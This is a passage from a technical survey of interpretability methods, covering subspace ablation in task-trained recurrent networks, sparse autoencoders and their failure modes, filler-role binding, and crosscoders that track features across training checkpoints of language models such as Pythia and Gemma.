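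The selective drops $\Delta^{\mathrm{sel}}$ are the accuracy losses on the tasks that the ablations target, and the collateral drops $\Delta^{\mathrm{col}}$ are the accuracy losses on the other task. The index uses the smaller selective drop and the larger collateral drop, so a single lopsided result can't produce a high score.

Ten tanh networks that judged either motion or colour provide an example:

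| Ablation | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion subspace | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour subspace | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Residual | 0.724 | 0.720 |

The average selective drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the average collateral drops are 0.036 and 0.026. Subtracting the larger collateral drop from the smaller selective drop gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Even a perfect dissociation that reduced each task to guessing would score only about 0.37, because guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 on these two-way choices. Removing the residual also lowers accuracy on each task by about 15 percentage points, so the two subspaces are not self-contained modules.

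The main comparison uses networks that learned 11 of the tasks from 2019. One task in the pair was to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and the other was to report the stronger of two stimuli. The index came out as follows:

| Activation function | Units ranked by FTV | Orthogonal map | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

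In the softplus networks, 74% of the units had a score above 0.5 or below −0.5, and ablating units was enough to separate the tasks. In the tanh networks, only 30% did, and ablating them caused so much collateral damage that the index was zero. A learned permutation reached only 0.08, so ranking by fractional task variance was not the main problem. A rotation recovered much of the separation, as Driscoll's account predicts. In the motion and colour networks, rotations scored near zero at every subspace size tested, and only invertible maps worked.

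In the same networks, directions that predicted a signal well had little causal effect on behaviour. The researchers used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal, and another for colour. These directions explained 77% and 76% of the variance, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The invertible maps needed subspaces of about 15 dimensions, out of 256, to reach their full effect.

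### Whether the search creates the separation

The search uses task labels, so a flexible enough map might produce a separation that the network doesn't have. The map's score can't come from quirks of the training trials, because the ablations are tested on held-out trials. The subspaces also can't merely contain information that the network ignores, because ablating them changes the network's answers. But the held-out trials come from the same tasks, so the test doesn't establish whether the split would hold under other conditions or whether other splits would work equally well.

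Saha and colleagues ran two controls on the motion and colour networks to address the flexibility of the maps. They compared each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts in different directions, and they trained new maps on shuffled targets. In this comparison, the average index was 0.261 for the learned maps, 0.0009 for the random maps and 0.010 for the maps trained on shuffled targets. An arbitrary map of the same flexibility is therefore very unlikely to produce the result. The researchers did not report these controls for the multitask networks that gave the values of 0.37 and 0.47.

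For those networks, the best evidence comes from pairs of tasks that share computations. In one pair, both tasks involved comparing two stimuli, but only one included a delay. In another pair, only one of the comparison tasks included a distracting modality. Even with the most favourable settings, invertible maps scored at most 0.052 on these pairs. The method therefore does not separate every pair of tasks, and it fails on pairs that require some of the same computations.

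However, the training procedure favours the more flexible maps. In the multitask networks, the search for a rotation started from units ranked by fractional task variance, and the search for an invertible map started from the finished rotation. Every 100 training rounds, the researchers estimated how selective each map's ablations would be, and they kept the version with the best estimate. A more flexible map therefore could not do worse than its starting point on that estimate, though it could on the final index, as in the softplus networks. Some improvement from units to rotations to invertible maps was likely for this reason alone. The rise from 0.00 to 0.37 is still too large to dismiss, but the rise from 0.37 to 0.47 is weaker evidence that the invertible map found something the rotation missed.

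### The evidence from vision and language models

According to the paper's abstract, content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, "dissociate under subspace ablation". But the methods section describes a retrieval test for these models, not ablation, and the discussion lists behavioural tests as a next step. Only the recurrent networks therefore provide evidence for the claim about ablation.

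For images, the researchers trained the map so that a content block placed different renderings of the same scene close together and a style block placed different scenes in the same artistic style close together. They then looked up the nearest neighbours of new images in each block. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, neighbours in the style block shared the image's style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content block did. The ratio was 7.2 when the map was a rotation and 1.1 when it was a permutation. The corresponding ratios for content were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0. Style retrieval was weak in the ResNet family of image networks, whichever map the researchers used.

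The language results follow a similar pattern. In Pythia-410M, permutations separated grammatical structure from meaning poorly, while rotations and invertible maps did much better. For images, shuffling the labels reduced the separation to chance. The method also failed, as it should, to separate an image's exact content from the digit it showed, because the content determines the digit.

These controls make it likely that the structure is present in the activations, but they don't show that the models use it. To test this, an experimenter could remove the content subspace and check whether a model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures.

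Saha and her co-authors also leave open how such subspaces develop during training. An experimenter could fit a new map and repeat the ablations at each checkpoint. Applying the final map to earlier checkpoints would not be enough, because a low score could mean either that the tasks were not yet separate or that they were separate along different directions.

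## Finding features when there are more of them than units

Rotations and other invertible maps can't separate features in superposition, where there are more features than units. An example with three features and two units shows why separating them is hard but may still be possible.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose that the features have the directions

$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad w_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87),$$

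which lie 120 degrees apart, and that the hidden state is $h=f_1w_1+f_2w_2+f_3w_3$, where the strengths $f$ are never negative. The inner product of any two directions is −0.5, so a reading along one direction also picks up −0.5 of each of the others.

As with the five arrows earlier, no rotation can give each of the three features its own axis. PCA returns only two axes, which are arbitrary if the features vary equally. Any other factorisation into two patterns can reproduce the data but can't return three directions. Allowing a third pattern doesn't give a unique answer either, because the three directions add up to zero. For example, strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 2) produce the same hidden state.

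Sparse activity makes it possible to recover the features. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 2, then $h=(2,0)$ and the three readings are 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU removes the negative values and leaves the correct strengths, (2, 0, 0). If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the ReLU's output has the right pair active but at half their true strengths. If all three are equally active, $h$ is zero, just as when none is, and no method can tell the two cases apart.

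Shi and colleagues show that the nonlinear step is essential, using two features that share one dimension in opposite directions, each active independently with probability $p$. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU readout explains $1-p/(1-p)$, which is 89% for $p=0.1$ and 99% for $p=0.01$. A feature can therefore be present even when a linear probe for it scores low.

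TCA can also sometimes separate the three features. If their task factors are linearly independent, and their training factors are too, the k-ranks are 2, 3 and 3, which just meets Kruskal's condition. But this requires the features to differ across tasks and over training, whereas sparse methods need only inputs on which few features are active together.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates feature directions from unlabelled activations. For a hidden state $h$ it computes

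$$z=\sigma(Uh+b),\qquad \hat h=Dz+c.$$

1. The encoder multiplies $h$ by the matrix $U$ and adds the bias $b$, which gives each latent a score.
2. The sparsity rule $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The remaining values are the latents' activations $z$.
3. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction, a column of $D$, and adds up the results and a constant $c$.
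4. Training adjusts $U$, $b$, $D$ and $c$ to reduce the squared error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, plus a penalty under some sparsity rules.

In the three-feature example, suppose the SAE has no biases and uses the three feature directions as both its encoder's rows and its decoder's columns. It then turns (2, 0) into the latent activations (2, 0, 0) and reconstructs (2, 0) from them.

Four sparsity rules are common:

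- L1 uses a ReLU and adds the penalty $\lambda\sum_i z_i$ to the loss. This also shrinks the latents that should be active. For the hidden state (2, 0), the loss is $(2-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is smallest at $z=2-\lambda/2$, so $\lambda=0.2$ gives 1.9 instead of 2.
- TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores for each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, so the inputs use $k$ latents on average but a complicated input can use more.
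- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets any score below it to zero.

To interpret a latent, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most strongly, write a description, and test whether the description predicts its activation on new inputs. But a good description is weak evidence that a latent matches one of the network's features. Shi and colleagues recount a 2021 study of the language model BERT in which annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that produced the strongest activations. They found one for 80% of the model's own coordinates and for 82% of random directions. In a 2026 experiment, SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random values, or held close to them, scored almost as well as fully trained ones on an automated test of descriptions (0.87 against 0.90).

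### Other ways to factorise the same table

Older methods differ from the SAE mainly in what they assume about the patterns and their strengths:

| Method | Assumption | Result in the three-feature example |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Directions at right angles, ranked by variance | Two arbitrary axes |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Strengths vary independently and are not bell-shaped | At most two directions |
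| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | Data, patterns and strengths are all non-negative | Not applicable, because the data include negative values |
| Semi-NMF | Only the strengths are non-negative | Three directions, but not a unique set |
| SAE | Few latents are active on each input | The right three, if the rule allows one active latent per input |

ICA can separate two perpendicular features that PCA can't, because ICA uses more information than the variances. In its usual form, though, ICA finds no more directions than there are units.

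Semi-NMF suits layers whose activations can be negative. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies it to the layers of a language model that process each token separately. The method approximates the activation table $A$ by $ZY$, where the columns of $Z$ are groups of neurons and $Y$ holds their non-negative strengths. The fit alternates between solving for $Z$ directly and rescaling the entries of $Y$. In the three-feature example, we could turn all three directions by 30 degrees and still fit every point with non-negative strengths, so semi-NMF alone does not rule out this solution. A sparsity rule would, because most points would then need two active directions instead of one.

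In recent tests, SAEs usually do better than PCA. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that SAEs with 64 active latents reconstructed activations better than PCA with 64 components. In a large benchmark that Shi and colleagues review, SAEs also beat principal components and single neurons at detecting concepts from a few units. Barez and colleagues consider semi-NMF competitive with SAEs in small tests, but large-scale comparisons are scarce.

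### Dead, split and absorbed latents

Latents that never activate are called dead. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that in some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to interpret. Dead latents are now a problem mostly because they waste compute. According to Shi and colleagues, up to 90% of latents died in large TopK dictionaries without countermeasures. Initializing the encoder as the decoder's transpose and training dead latents on the remaining error kept the share of dead latents to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million.

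Splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones, is harder to detect because each piece looks like a sensible latent. The loss can favour splitting even when the data has no finer structure, so the narrower latents do not prove that the network makes finer distinctions. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the data came from two clusters in 100 dimensions, and a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two.

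*MetaSAEs* (2026) penalises latents that decompose into others, to counter the related problem of latents that combine several concepts. In GPT-2 large, the resulting latents were active together less often and their descriptions scored better, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

In absorption, a specific latent fires in place of a more general one on some inputs. Suppose that a network represents "starts with S" along $w_1$ and the word "short" along a perpendicular direction $w_2$. On "short", both features have strength 1, so an SAE with one latent for each feature has an L1 penalty of 2. Now suppose instead that the second latent's decoder direction is $w_1+w_2$ and the first latent's encoder reads along $w_1-w_2$. On "short", the first latent's score is 1 − 1 = 0, and the second reconstructs the whole activation by itself, for a penalty of 1. The reconstruction is still perfect on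 every word, but the "starts with S" latent no longer fires on "short".

Shi and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma-2-2B that detects words beginning with S fairly well but doesn't activate on "short". Ablating a separate latent for "short" at that word lowered the model's preference for the correct letter by more than 6 logits (the units of a model's output scores), while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. An experimenter who ablated only the general latent would have concluded that the model doesn't need the first-letter feature for this word.

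*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reduces absorption by requiring each nested portion of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own, so the early latents must stay general. The measured absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. However, the researchers chose the nesting, and the network may not organise its features in the same hierarchy.

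### Different dictionaries from different random seeds

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights can learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that only about 30% of latents recurred in another run on Llama-3-8B. Delisle and Tan found that the problem can be worst for the latents researchers most want to study. They ranked latents by how much ablating each one harmed the model's predictions, and counted a latent as matched if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one from another run. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

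The cause is a handful of extremely large activations, which can put up to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. Suppose this component is the direction (1, 0) and the SAE has to reconstruct (16, 0). One latent along (1, 0) can do this with an activation of 16. So can two latents along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 10, because their second coordinates cancel. Another run can use a different cancelling set. Removing the first latent of the pair leaves (8, −6), which halves the first coordinate and makes the second nonzero. In four models, removing only the parts of the top latents outside the first component did 88–100% as much damage as removing those latents entirely. The latents therefore ranked highly largely because removing them disrupted the cancellation.

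TopK places no cost on cancelling pairs if they fit within its limit. An L1 penalty does, since the pair's activations add up to 20 instead of 16. The share of the top 50 latents that recurred depended heavily on the rule:

| Model | Variance along first component | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 33% | 32% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 100% |
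| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76% | 97% |

Adding an L1 penalty to TopK raised the share in GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9% and barely changed the reconstruction. The number of latents partly aligned with the dominant direction rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, but 72% of them now recurred. Under the simplest version of the explanation, the penalty would have left a single latent along that direction.

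The most direct fix is to remove the first principal component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred across runs. For an existing dictionary, an experimenter can exclude latents aligned with that component from the ranking, which removes fewer than 4% of the active ones. Neither fix makes the whole dictionary reproducible. Even with the component removed, a large share of all latents had no match in another run.

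Unstable latents can still contain stable information. Shi and colleagues review a 2026 study in which latents that did not recur lay mostly in subspaces that did recur. In that case, the subspace is a better candidate for a unit than any single latent in it.

### Latents that are active much of the time

The latents in a dictionary are supposed to be rarely active, but some are active on 10–50% of tokens. Some researchers treat these dense latents as a training fault and penalise them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many of them reflect something the network represents all the time.

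In their main test, they removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents, dense latents appeared again. Some of the dense latents had plausible roles, such as tracking the position within a sentence or favouring next words with a particular first letter. Ablating one pair lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, so its probability was concentrated on fewer words.

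The test makes it unlikely that dense latents are accidents of training, but can't show that each one matches a dense feature. If a dense latent were a mixture of many sparse features, removing its subspace would remove that mixture too. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

The method partly determines the form these latents take. Dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains the pairs as the best way to use nonnegative latents to encode a quantity that can be positive or negative. The pairs disappear under AbsoluteTopK, a rule that allows negative activations. Setting the sparsity limit $k$ high can also produce dense latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found many of them in GPT-2 small when $k$ was 512, close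 to the layer's width of 768, where a solution resembling PCA becomes competitive.

The two readings are therefore compatible. The network may well use a dense direction, which the SAE splits into two latents. Experimenters should ablate both latents in such a pair together.

### What the dictionary leaves out

High explained variance can hide large omissions. If one direction contains 99% of the variance, an SAE that rebuilds it perfectly but misses 30% of the remaining variance still explains 99.7% of the total. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first principal component.

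Larger dictionaries explain more of the variance, but only up to a point. For Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues cite a fitted curve that levels off at 18.6% of variance unexplained, though the curve extrapolates beyond the dictionary sizes tested. The unexplained part can matter to the model. In one study of subject-verb agreement, removing it from the residual stream severely disrupted a circuit built from latents.

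Even the variance an SAE explains may not come from the right features. Researchers can check this with synthetic data, such as *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which puts 16,384 known features into 768 dimensions. In another synthetic test, described by Shi and colleagues, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, two types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three feature directions. These features had random directions and no hierarchy, so the figure doesn't carry over to language models, but the test shows that an SAE can explain much of the variance without finding the features.

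### When the unit is a filler in a role

All these dictionaries treat a hidden state as a sum of directions, which is a problem when order matters. If "cats", "chase" and "dogs" each contribute one fixed direction, then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks solve this by multiplication. They call an element such as "cats" a filler and its position, such as subject, a role. Each has its own vector, and the hidden state is

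$$h=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b,$$

where $f_i\otimes r_i$ is the table of products of every entry of the filler vector with every entry of the role vector. If "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1), the two sentences give different tables, leaving out the verb:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

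To test this, the researchers chose the fillers and roles for a task and fitted their vectors, along with $W$ and $b$, so that the formula reproduced a network's hidden states. They then replaced the real hidden state with the formula's output and checked whether the network still gave the same answer. Behaviour stayed largely unchanged in small networks that manipulated lists and in seven large language models. They studied one of the language models, GPT-OSS-20b, in detail on arithmetic, logic, code and language.

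They also edited the hidden state for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the subject's adjective role to the object's. The network then behaved as if its input were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is causal evidence that the network combines fillers with roles, which a substitution test alone would not provide.

A dictionary could represent the same information with a separate latent for each combination, such as "cats as subject". With 10,000 words and 20 roles, it would need 200,000 latents, compared with 10,020 vectors if each filler and each role has one. A better argument against separate directions is that a formula fitted without any sentences that had "scientist" as the subject still worked on such sentences. This generalisation would be surprising if each combination had its own unrelated direction. However, these tasks have an obvious division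 into fillers and roles, whereas nobody knows what the roles would be for a behaviour such as flattery.

Some dense latents may be related to this kind of binding. Sun and colleagues found pairs of these latents that marked different topics in different passages. They steered Gemma 2 2B along these pairs and had a language model judge the results against example texts. It found only 2–5% of the results unclear when the examples came from the same passage, but 53–80% when they came from other passages. A single description of such a latent would therefore be wrong for most texts.

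### Looking for the units behind one behaviour

If the experimenter can already name the properties a behaviour depends on, a simpler method than an SAE is often a better place to start. This method subtracts the overall average activation from the average over inputs with a given property and uses the difference as a direction. Shi and colleagues describe a test of it in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must name the recipient of a gift. SAEs trained on those sentences did nearly as well as the simple directions in tests of causal control. SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test, although they had also received less tuning.

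An SAE is more useful when the relevant properties are unknown. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, about 100 latents explained most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. But reproducible latents do not necessarily control a behaviour. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from the top 50 and edited them to try to switch the model's choice between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, no edits succeeded with the original ranking, and leaving out latents aligned with the first principal component raised the success rate to 31.9%. The same correction achieved only 9.0% in GPT-2 and 4.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

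Testing groups of latents is therefore safer than looking for the single latent behind a behaviour. A group should include the narrower latents that may have absorbed part of a general one, and opposite pairs of dense latents. Training a second SAE from a new random start shows whether the same latents, or at least the same subspace, recur. The experimenter should also run the model with the SAE's leftover error removed. If the behaviour disappears with every latent intact, it depends on something the dictionary missed.

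## Comparing training checkpoints with one shared dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes one checkpoint. One way to follow a feature through training is to train an SAE on each checkpoint and match their latents. But an SAE's latents depend partly on its random starting weights, so a latent with no match at the next checkpoint doesn't prove that the network changed. A feature's direction can also rotate during training, which makes it harder to match latents by comparing decoder directions.

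Matching can still work in small models. The project *sparse features through time* reports successful matches between SAEs trained on different checkpoints of Pythia-70M. Crosscoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, avoid the matching step by training a single dictionary on all the checkpoints at once.

### One list of latent activations, one decoder per checkpoint

To train a crosscoder, the experimenter runs the same inputs through every checkpoint. If $h_k$ is the hidden state at checkpoint $k$, the crosscoder computes

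$$z=\sigma\Big(\sum_k U_k h_k+b\Big),\qquad \hat h_k=D_k z+c_k.$$

Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix $U_k$. The crosscoder adds up the scores from all of them and applies the sparsity rule $\sigma$, which gives one list of latent activations $z$ for the input. Each checkpoint's decoder $D_k$ then rebuilds that checkpoint's hidden state from the same list. In the original version, training minimises

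$$\mathcal L=\sum_k\lVert h_k-\hat h_k\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i\sum_k\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert,$$

where $d_{i,k}$ is latent $i$'s direction at checkpoint $k$ and its length $\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert$ is the decoder norm. If a feature does not exist at some checkpoint, a nonzero decoder there adds noise to the reconstruction and raises the penalty, so training pushes that norm towards zero.

Because the penalty adds the norms separately, it discourages even small norms. Suppose a latent has a decoder norm of 1 at one checkpoint. Giving it a norm of 0.1 at a second checkpoint raises the sum from 1 to 1.1. If the penalty instead used the norm of the two decoder vectors concatenated, it would rise only to about 1.005, which is almost no pressure to remove small norms. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that the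 concatenated version does not produce latents exclusive to one model.

Leaving out the constants, the crosscoder approximates the activation of unit $n$ on input $j$ at checkpoint $k$ as

$$x[n,j,k]\approx\sum_i z_i[j]\,D_i[n,k].$$

Each crosscoder latent has one pattern of activity over the inputs and a table of its directions at every checkpoint, so a feature that moves from unit 1 to unit 2 to unit 3 needs only one latent. A time-slicing component in sliceTCA has the same form, with moments in place of inputs. A crosscoder relies on sparsity to choose among mixtures that fit equally well under sliceTCA, so its results depend heavily on the sparsity rule.

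### Dating a feature from its decoder norms

For two checkpoints, the **relative decoder norm** of latent $i$ is

$$\frac{\lVert d_{i,2}\rVert}{\lVert d_{i,1}\rVert+\lVert d_{i,2}\rVert}.$$

It is 0 for a latent that only the first checkpoint uses, 1 for one that only the second uses, and 0.5 for one with equal norms. For a longer series, we can divide each norm by the latent's largest:

| Latent | Norms at checkpoints 1 to 4 | Divided by the largest | Reading |
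|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.2, 1.6, 2 | 0, 0.1, 0.8, 1 | Mostly appears between checkpoints 2 and 3 |
| B | 3, 3, 0.3, 0 | 1, 1, 0.1, 0 | Mostly disappears between checkpoints 2 and 3 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Present throughout |

Between checkpoints 2 and 3, the relative decoder norms are 1.6/1.8 = 0.89 for A, 0.3/3.3 = 0.09 for B and 0.5 for C. Norm sizes can't be compared between latents, so it doesn't matter that B's norms start six times as large as C's. Doubling all of B's norms and halving its activations would leave the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged. As He and colleagues point out, only the shape of a latent's norm history is meaningful. Any comparison over training also requires the activations at different checkpoints to be on a common scale. Latent C may still have changed direction, which the norms don't measure. The cosine between its decoder vectors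 at two checkpoints shows how far it rotated.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tested whether a latent's decoder norm at a checkpoint reflects how well that checkpoint represents the feature. For each latent and checkpoint, they trained a linear probe to predict from that checkpoint's activations alone whether the latent was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.867 with the decoder norms. The norm is therefore a good guide to whether a checkpoint represents a feature, though it doesn't show whether the model uses the feature at that checkpoint.

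### From word endings to grammatical classes

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, added a measure of how much the model uses each feature. They looked for points in training where Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject-verb agreement or its middle-layer activations shifted, and studied the model after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. They then trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the middle layer.

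Each test item has a correct and a wrong next token, such as "have" and "has" after "The octopi". The researchers scored the model's preference as

$$m=\log p(\text{wrong})-\log p(\text{correct}).$$

A latent's **indirect effect** at checkpoint $k$, $\mathrm{IE}_k$, is the rise in $m$ when its activation is set to zero, so a latent with a positive effect helps the model choose correctly. Ablating thousands of latents one at a time would be slow. The researchers instead estimated the effects with integrated gradients, which average the slope of $m$ at ten points between the ablated and the actual activation and multiply it by the change in activation. The **relative indirect effect** is each checkpoint's share of the total:

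$$\mathrm{RelIE}_k=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_k|}{\sum_l|\mathrm{IE}_l|}.$$

Effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 give shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Because the formula uses absolute values, a latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same share at both.

The researchers took the ten latents with the largest effects at each checkpoint and described each one from the text that activated it most, without seeing its shares. Some examples:

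| What the latent detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns, mostly for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied on latents for particular words and endings. Later it relied more on latents for grammatical classes, and new ones kept appearing after accuracy had levelled off. But of the nine leading latents specific to the final checkpoint, two detect line breaks and another had no clear interpretation. The crosscoder also describes the final checkpoint less completely. Substituting its reconstruction for the real activations raised the model's prediction loss by 0.03, 0.16 and 0.54 at the three checkpoints, though the early increases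 were small partly because those checkpoints predicted text poorly to begin with.

To check the measure, the researchers ablated the leading latents one by one in crosscoders trained on pairs of checkpoints. The ratio of the damage at the two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the relative indirect effect and 0.787 with the relative decoder norm. The comparison favours the indirect effect because it estimates the result of the same ablation. The results still show that the estimates are accurate enough for this purpose and that decoder norms can be misleading. On one agreement task, the norm's correlation was only 0.316 for the checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens.

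Any measure based on outputs may date a feature's emergence too late, as the example of "The keys to the cabinet" showed. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so the first of the three checkpoints is close to step 500. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues could use a probe to read the subject's number from the hidden state almost perfectly, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Ablating a latent at that stage might barely change the output even if the latent already encodes the subject's number.

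In BLOOM, a multilingual model, Bayazit and colleagues found that many of the important early latents were specific to one language. By 341 billion training tokens, languages in Latin script shared more of their top ten latents, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer. Most of Hindi's overlap with the other languages came from latents for punctuation.

### Histories over a whole training run

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Every latent needs an encoder row and a decoder column for each checkpoint, so their largest dictionary, with 98,304 latents for a layer of 768 neurons, has about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many as Pythia-160M itself. The shared dictionary still explained about as much variance at each checkpoint as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone, with a similar number of active latents.

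The researchers also changed the sparsity rule so that a latent can switch off at individual checkpoints. Latent $i$ contributes at checkpoint $k$ only if $z_i\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert$ exceeds a learned threshold.

Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the untrained network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then faded. The others began to form mainly around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, which falls between the first two checkpoints that Bayazit and colleagues used. Most of these later latents were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints, close to the maximum of 66% (21 of 32) for a latent that appears at step 1,000.

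The latents' directions before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to their directions afterwards. However, latents that form around step 1,000 have very small decoder norms before then, so their earlier directions may be mostly noise. The directions kept rotating slowly for the rest of training, which is better evidence that features change direction.

Simpler latents tended to appear earlier in training. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and latents for continuing a repeated sequence mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The later range begins at 20 billion tokens, well after induction heads formed in the models studied in 2022, so the repeated-sequence latents probably don't mark the formation of those heads. A language model rated the complexity of 100 latents, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when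 the latents peaked, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

The team used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are" to link these histories to behaviour. Latents for plural nouns appeared first, followed by latents that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Three different latents had the largest estimated effect at different checkpoints. Removing a few dozen leading latents disrupted performance, and keeping only those latents restored it.

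Later work applies the same idea to sequences of tasks and to weights. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses one decoder per task to follow how a network's features change as it learns new tasks. He et al. train their dictionary on weights instead of activations. It reconstructs each token's row of the readout matrix at 32 checkpoints, so they don't need to run text through the model.

Their results are a reason for caution about histories that begin at initialisation. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the readout latents peaked early and then decayed, but the share was only 0.02% in a dictionary fitted from step 256 onwards. The team also trained small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. The median latent peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the usual rate, at step 64 with the usual rate and at step 32 with four times that rate, although final losses were nearly equal. There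 was only one run at each setting, but this is direct evidence that the learning rate affects when readout latents develop.

### Latents that only look exclusive

The sparsity penalty can make a latent look exclusive to one checkpoint even when the feature exists at several. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this can happen. The paper compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, but its arguments also apply to training checkpoints.

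They call one of them **complete shrinkage**. In an ordinary SAE, the L1 penalty shrinks a lone active latent by $\lambda/2$. In a crosscoder, it shrinks the latent's contribution at each checkpoint by that amount, stopping at zero. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and a feature's true strengths at four checkpoints are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 2. The crosscoder learns contributions of 0, 0, 0.3 and 1.5, so the feature seems to appear at the third checkpoint, although it was growing from the start.

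The other is **latent decoupling**. A shared latent with decoder norms of 1 and 1 adds $z(1+1)=2z$ to the penalty. Two exclusive latents that are active on the same inputs, one with norms 1 and 0 and the other with 0 and 1, also add $z+z=2z$. The reconstructions are identical too, so the loss does not favour the shared latent. The researchers found pairs of base-only and chat-only latents with the same direction.

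To detect both problems, they developed **latent scaling**. It takes a latent's direction in the chat model, $d$, and finds the multiplier that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_j\lVert\beta\,z[j]\,d-h_{\text{base}}[j]\rVert^2.$$

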